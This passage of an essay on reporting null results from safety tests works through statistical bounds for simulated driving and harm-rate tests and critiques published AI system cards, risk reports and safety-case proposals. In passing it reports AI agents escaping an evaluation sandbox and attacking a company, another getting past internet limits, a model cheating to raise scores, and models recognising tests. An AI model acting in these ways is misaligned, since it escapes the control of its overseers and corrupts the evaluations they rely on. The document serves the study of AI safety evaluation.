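The same choice of unit arises for a null result. If none of the 328 prompts had drawn a harmful reply, the testers could have reported a bound of $2.996/328$, or 0.91%, per prompt, or $2.996/1{,}640$, or 0.18%, per reply. Each bound would be correct for its unit, but the 0.18% would apply only to the average over those 328 prompts.

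### Two statements rewritten

The engineers originally wrote "no collisions in 10,000 simulated drives". A full version, with invented details where the example had none, might read as follows.

> Version 7 of the controller had no recorded collision in 10,000 simulated drives of 60 seconds each. A collision means that the distance to the vehicle ahead reached zero. Our detector flagged all 200 collisions that we staged to check it. For each drive we drew the speed, starting distance, position of the other car and lighting independently from the distribution in the appendix. We fixed the number of drives beforehand and discarded none, and this is the first version we have tested this way. On that mix of drives, the collision rate is below 3.8 in 10,000 at 95% confidence (one-sided). The smallest gap was 0.4 metres. We also ran one falsification campaign of 5,000 simulations and found no collision.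 The same procedure had found 18 of 20 planted flaws and raised no false alarms on 20 unmodified copies. We have not changed the controller or the simulator since. The simulator does not simulate a low sun, so we make no claim about driving towards one. For other conditions on real roads, our only direct evidence is 500 test-track drives without a collision, which put the collision rate below 0.6% on the track's mix of drives.

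The bound is 3.8 in 10,000 instead of 3.0 because it allows for two possible errors, one about the controller and one about the detector. Giving each a 2.5% chance keeps the total at 5%. The constant then rises from 2.996 to $\ln 40 = 3.689$, and the detector's guaranteed rate falls to $0.025^{1/200}$, or 98.2%. The bound is therefore $3.689/(0.982 \times 10{,}000)$, or 3.8 in 10,000.

The other statement is "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts". Again some of the details are invented, including the families and the judge's record.

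> We fixed a list of 520 AdvBench prompts in advance and sent each to the model once, at the default settings and without external filters. Our judge marked no reply as harmful. In a separate check, it caught 90% of the replies that people had marked as harmful. Averaged over these 520 prompts, the chance of a harmful reply is below 0.64% at 95% confidence (one-sided). The prompts fall into about 52 families of ten similar requests. For new requests of the same kinds, the bound is about 0.9%, if the correlation within families is at most 0.1. A model that gave harmful replies to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have passed this test 63% of the time. We make no claim about attackers, because we did not search for ways round the model's refusals, or about the harm rate in use, because these prompts do not resemble ordinary questions. The released model has a new system prompt, which we have not tested.

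The 0.64% is $2.996/(0.9 \times 520)$, treating the judge's 90% as known. It doesn't require the prompts to be unrelated. If prompt $i$ draws a harmful reply with probability $p_i$, and the model samples each reply separately, the chance of a clean sheet is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{520}(1-p_i) \le (1-\bar p)^{520},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The bound on that average therefore holds however similar the prompts are. Clustering starts to matter when someone extends the claim to requests that were not in the test, and the 0.9% comes from the beta-binomial model for clustered prompts.

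For readers without statistics, the most useful sentence is probably the one that gives the chance that a model with a given rate of harm would have passed the same test. If the judge made no errors, a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts would pass a 520-prompt test with probability $0.999^{520}$, or 59%. Most people who read "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts" would not guess that such a model passes more often than not.

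### What developers publish now

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from 2023 to 2025 on major language models and found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described how the tests depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

Null results in 2026 are often worded carefully. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, includes the sentence "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This is the lowest claim on the ladder. To weigh it, a reader needs the definition of critical severity, the effort that went into the search, and how often the same searchers find such jailbreaks in models that have them. The summary also reports "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. That phrase could follow a month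 of expert work or an afternoon of prompting, and a reader would need the search budget and positive-control rate to distinguish the two.

Anthropic also reports several results as "comparable" to those of an earlier model. This is another kind of null result, because the testers looked for a difference and found no clear one. Kaur calculates that two runs of 520 prompts would detect a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,700 prompts per model. A report that calls results "comparable" should therefore state the sample size and the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected.

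Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a safety case. For the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, the argument consists of eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One of the eight is that severe misalignment of a pervasive and unknown kind, which nobody has found, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training, with the training processes themselves, and with an alignment assessment. The experience with adversarial training seems to serve partly as a positive control. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

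OpenAI has recently focused on who must make the safety argument and who may object to it. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. The guidelines also call for developers to set thresholds for blocking a run if models recognise tests too often.

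*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a separate person must write a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, a plan to pause all affected training must take effect at once, which handles changes since testing better than a line in a report would. The report still needs to state the trial unit, the bound and the stopping rule, because a dissenter can only ask for them and no one can check a number that hasn't been produced.

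By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. It also described a red-teaming exercise in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the training sandbox. OpenAI has unusually good positive controls for this search. In July 2026 its agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face, and in September another agent got past its internet restrictions. Engineers could rebuild copies of the sandbox with the gaps those agents used and count how often the red team finds them. Reporting that "the red team found no way out of the current sandbox, but found the July gap in 19 of 20 rebuilt copies" would give far stronger evidence than reporting the first half alone.

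Test results have already failed, in one public case, to predict how a model would behave in use. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a post from July, OpenAI (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. The earlier test results could all have been accurate for shorter tasks.

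Other publishers leave out the unit. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to raise its score at a rate of 0.8% "across 25 test scenarios", according to the security company Gray Swan. One scenario in 25 would be 4%, so the unit must be smaller than a scenario. If the figure means one run in 125, and all the runs are independent, the 95% interval is 0.02% to 4.4%. If runs of the same scenario always agree, there are only 25 trials, and the figure could not be 0.8%. The actual dependence between runs is somewhere between these extremes, and a reader can't tell where from the percentage.

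The unit tested may also be wrong for the claim. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, where conversations run over many messages. Finding no failures on 520 opening messages puts no bound on how often the model fails at the tenth message.

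*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argues that a hypothetical AI agent working inside a company won't smuggle out sensitive data. The evidence is a test in which a red team deliberately builds models that try to do so. The argument depends on the claims that the red team got the most out of the models' abilities, that the safeguards work at least as well in deployment, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the test to real use. The first claim is about the strength of the search. The other two are about the link to real use, which is where a null result needs the most support. The sketch shows what the argument should look like but can't supply measured values. Kaur finds that the institute's evaluation programme, like Anthropic's scaling policy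 and the work of the evaluation organisation METR, addresses whether good behaviour carries over to new situations more directly than it addresses sample size or resemblance to real use.

### Numerical confidence or recorded doubts

People who write safety cases disagree about whether the finished argument should come with a number. Those in favour point out that the decision needs one. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of being wrong. If releasing an unsafe model is $L$ times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are $O_0$ before testing, the null result needs a likelihood ratio of at most

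$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

With $L = 100$ and even odds, $\tau$ is 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100 (again against a model that is half as harmful). Raising $L$ to a million takes only 2,743, because the number of prompts grows with the logarithm of $L$. Lowering the harm rate to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the number of prompts by a hundred. For a regulator, arguing over the exact severity of a catastrophe therefore matters less than deciding how rare a failure the test must detect.

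Stating probabilities as numbers also lets readers check whether the evidence in an argument supports its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* bases its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence, which it rates as making such misalignment "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that these words meant 10%, 30%, 30% and 10%, each starting from even odds. If the four lines are independent, the odds multiply to $\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{3}{7} \times \frac{3}{7} \times \frac{1}{9}$, a probability of about 0.2%. If they all rest on the same observations, the probability stays near 10%, and "very unlikely" could describe either figure.

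The opposing view is that a single number hides the doubts that matter most. Ten thousand clean drives give the same precise bound even if the detector was switched off. The prior odds in Kaur's formula usually come from the developers, and a developer who starts at a 10% chance that the model is unsafe needs only 478 clean prompts, while a neutral party needs 915. Kaur would like to limit the confidence claimed in a safety case to the combined strength of its evidence, but isn't sure this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

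In Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the writers of a safety case record every reason they can find for doubting a step. Each reason is called a defeater, and the writers either refute it with evidence, change the argument, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Two defeaters for the 10,000 drives are "The detector may miss contact with a wing mirror" and "The team may have stopped when the bound looked good". Most of the fields in a good report of a null result are there to address defeaters like these.

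The usual objection is that a list of answered doubts gives no overall measure of safety. A reader can't tell whether a system with twelve resolved doubts and two residual ones is safe enough, and the writers may list only the doubts they can answer. In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi otherwise welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but worries about this habit of listing, and doubts that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI's rule that another person must write the dissent helps with doubts that the training team would prefer to leave out. It doesn't help with doubts that nobody has thought of, but a calculated probability leaves those out too.

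The two approaches can be combined. Suppose the engineers put the probability that the controller's collision rate exceeds the bound at 5%, assuming that the tests worked as described. They also record three remaining doubts, about the detector, the simulator's random numbers and an unlogged update, and give each a 2% chance of invalidating the result. The chance that the rate exceeds the bound or the result is invalid is then at most $5 + 3 \times 2 = 11\%$, whether or not the doubts are related. The 2% figures are guesses, but a critic can now see them and argue for 10% each, which would raise the maximum to 35%.

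Engineers can measure a detector's miss rate or the correlation between similar prompts, so the bound should account for these. Other doubts shouldn't be given even a guessed number. For now, whether a model would behave differently if it knew that nobody was testing it is closer to this second kind. In the safety case, developers should state such a doubt in words next to the claim it could undermine, along with the observation that would make them withdraw that claim.
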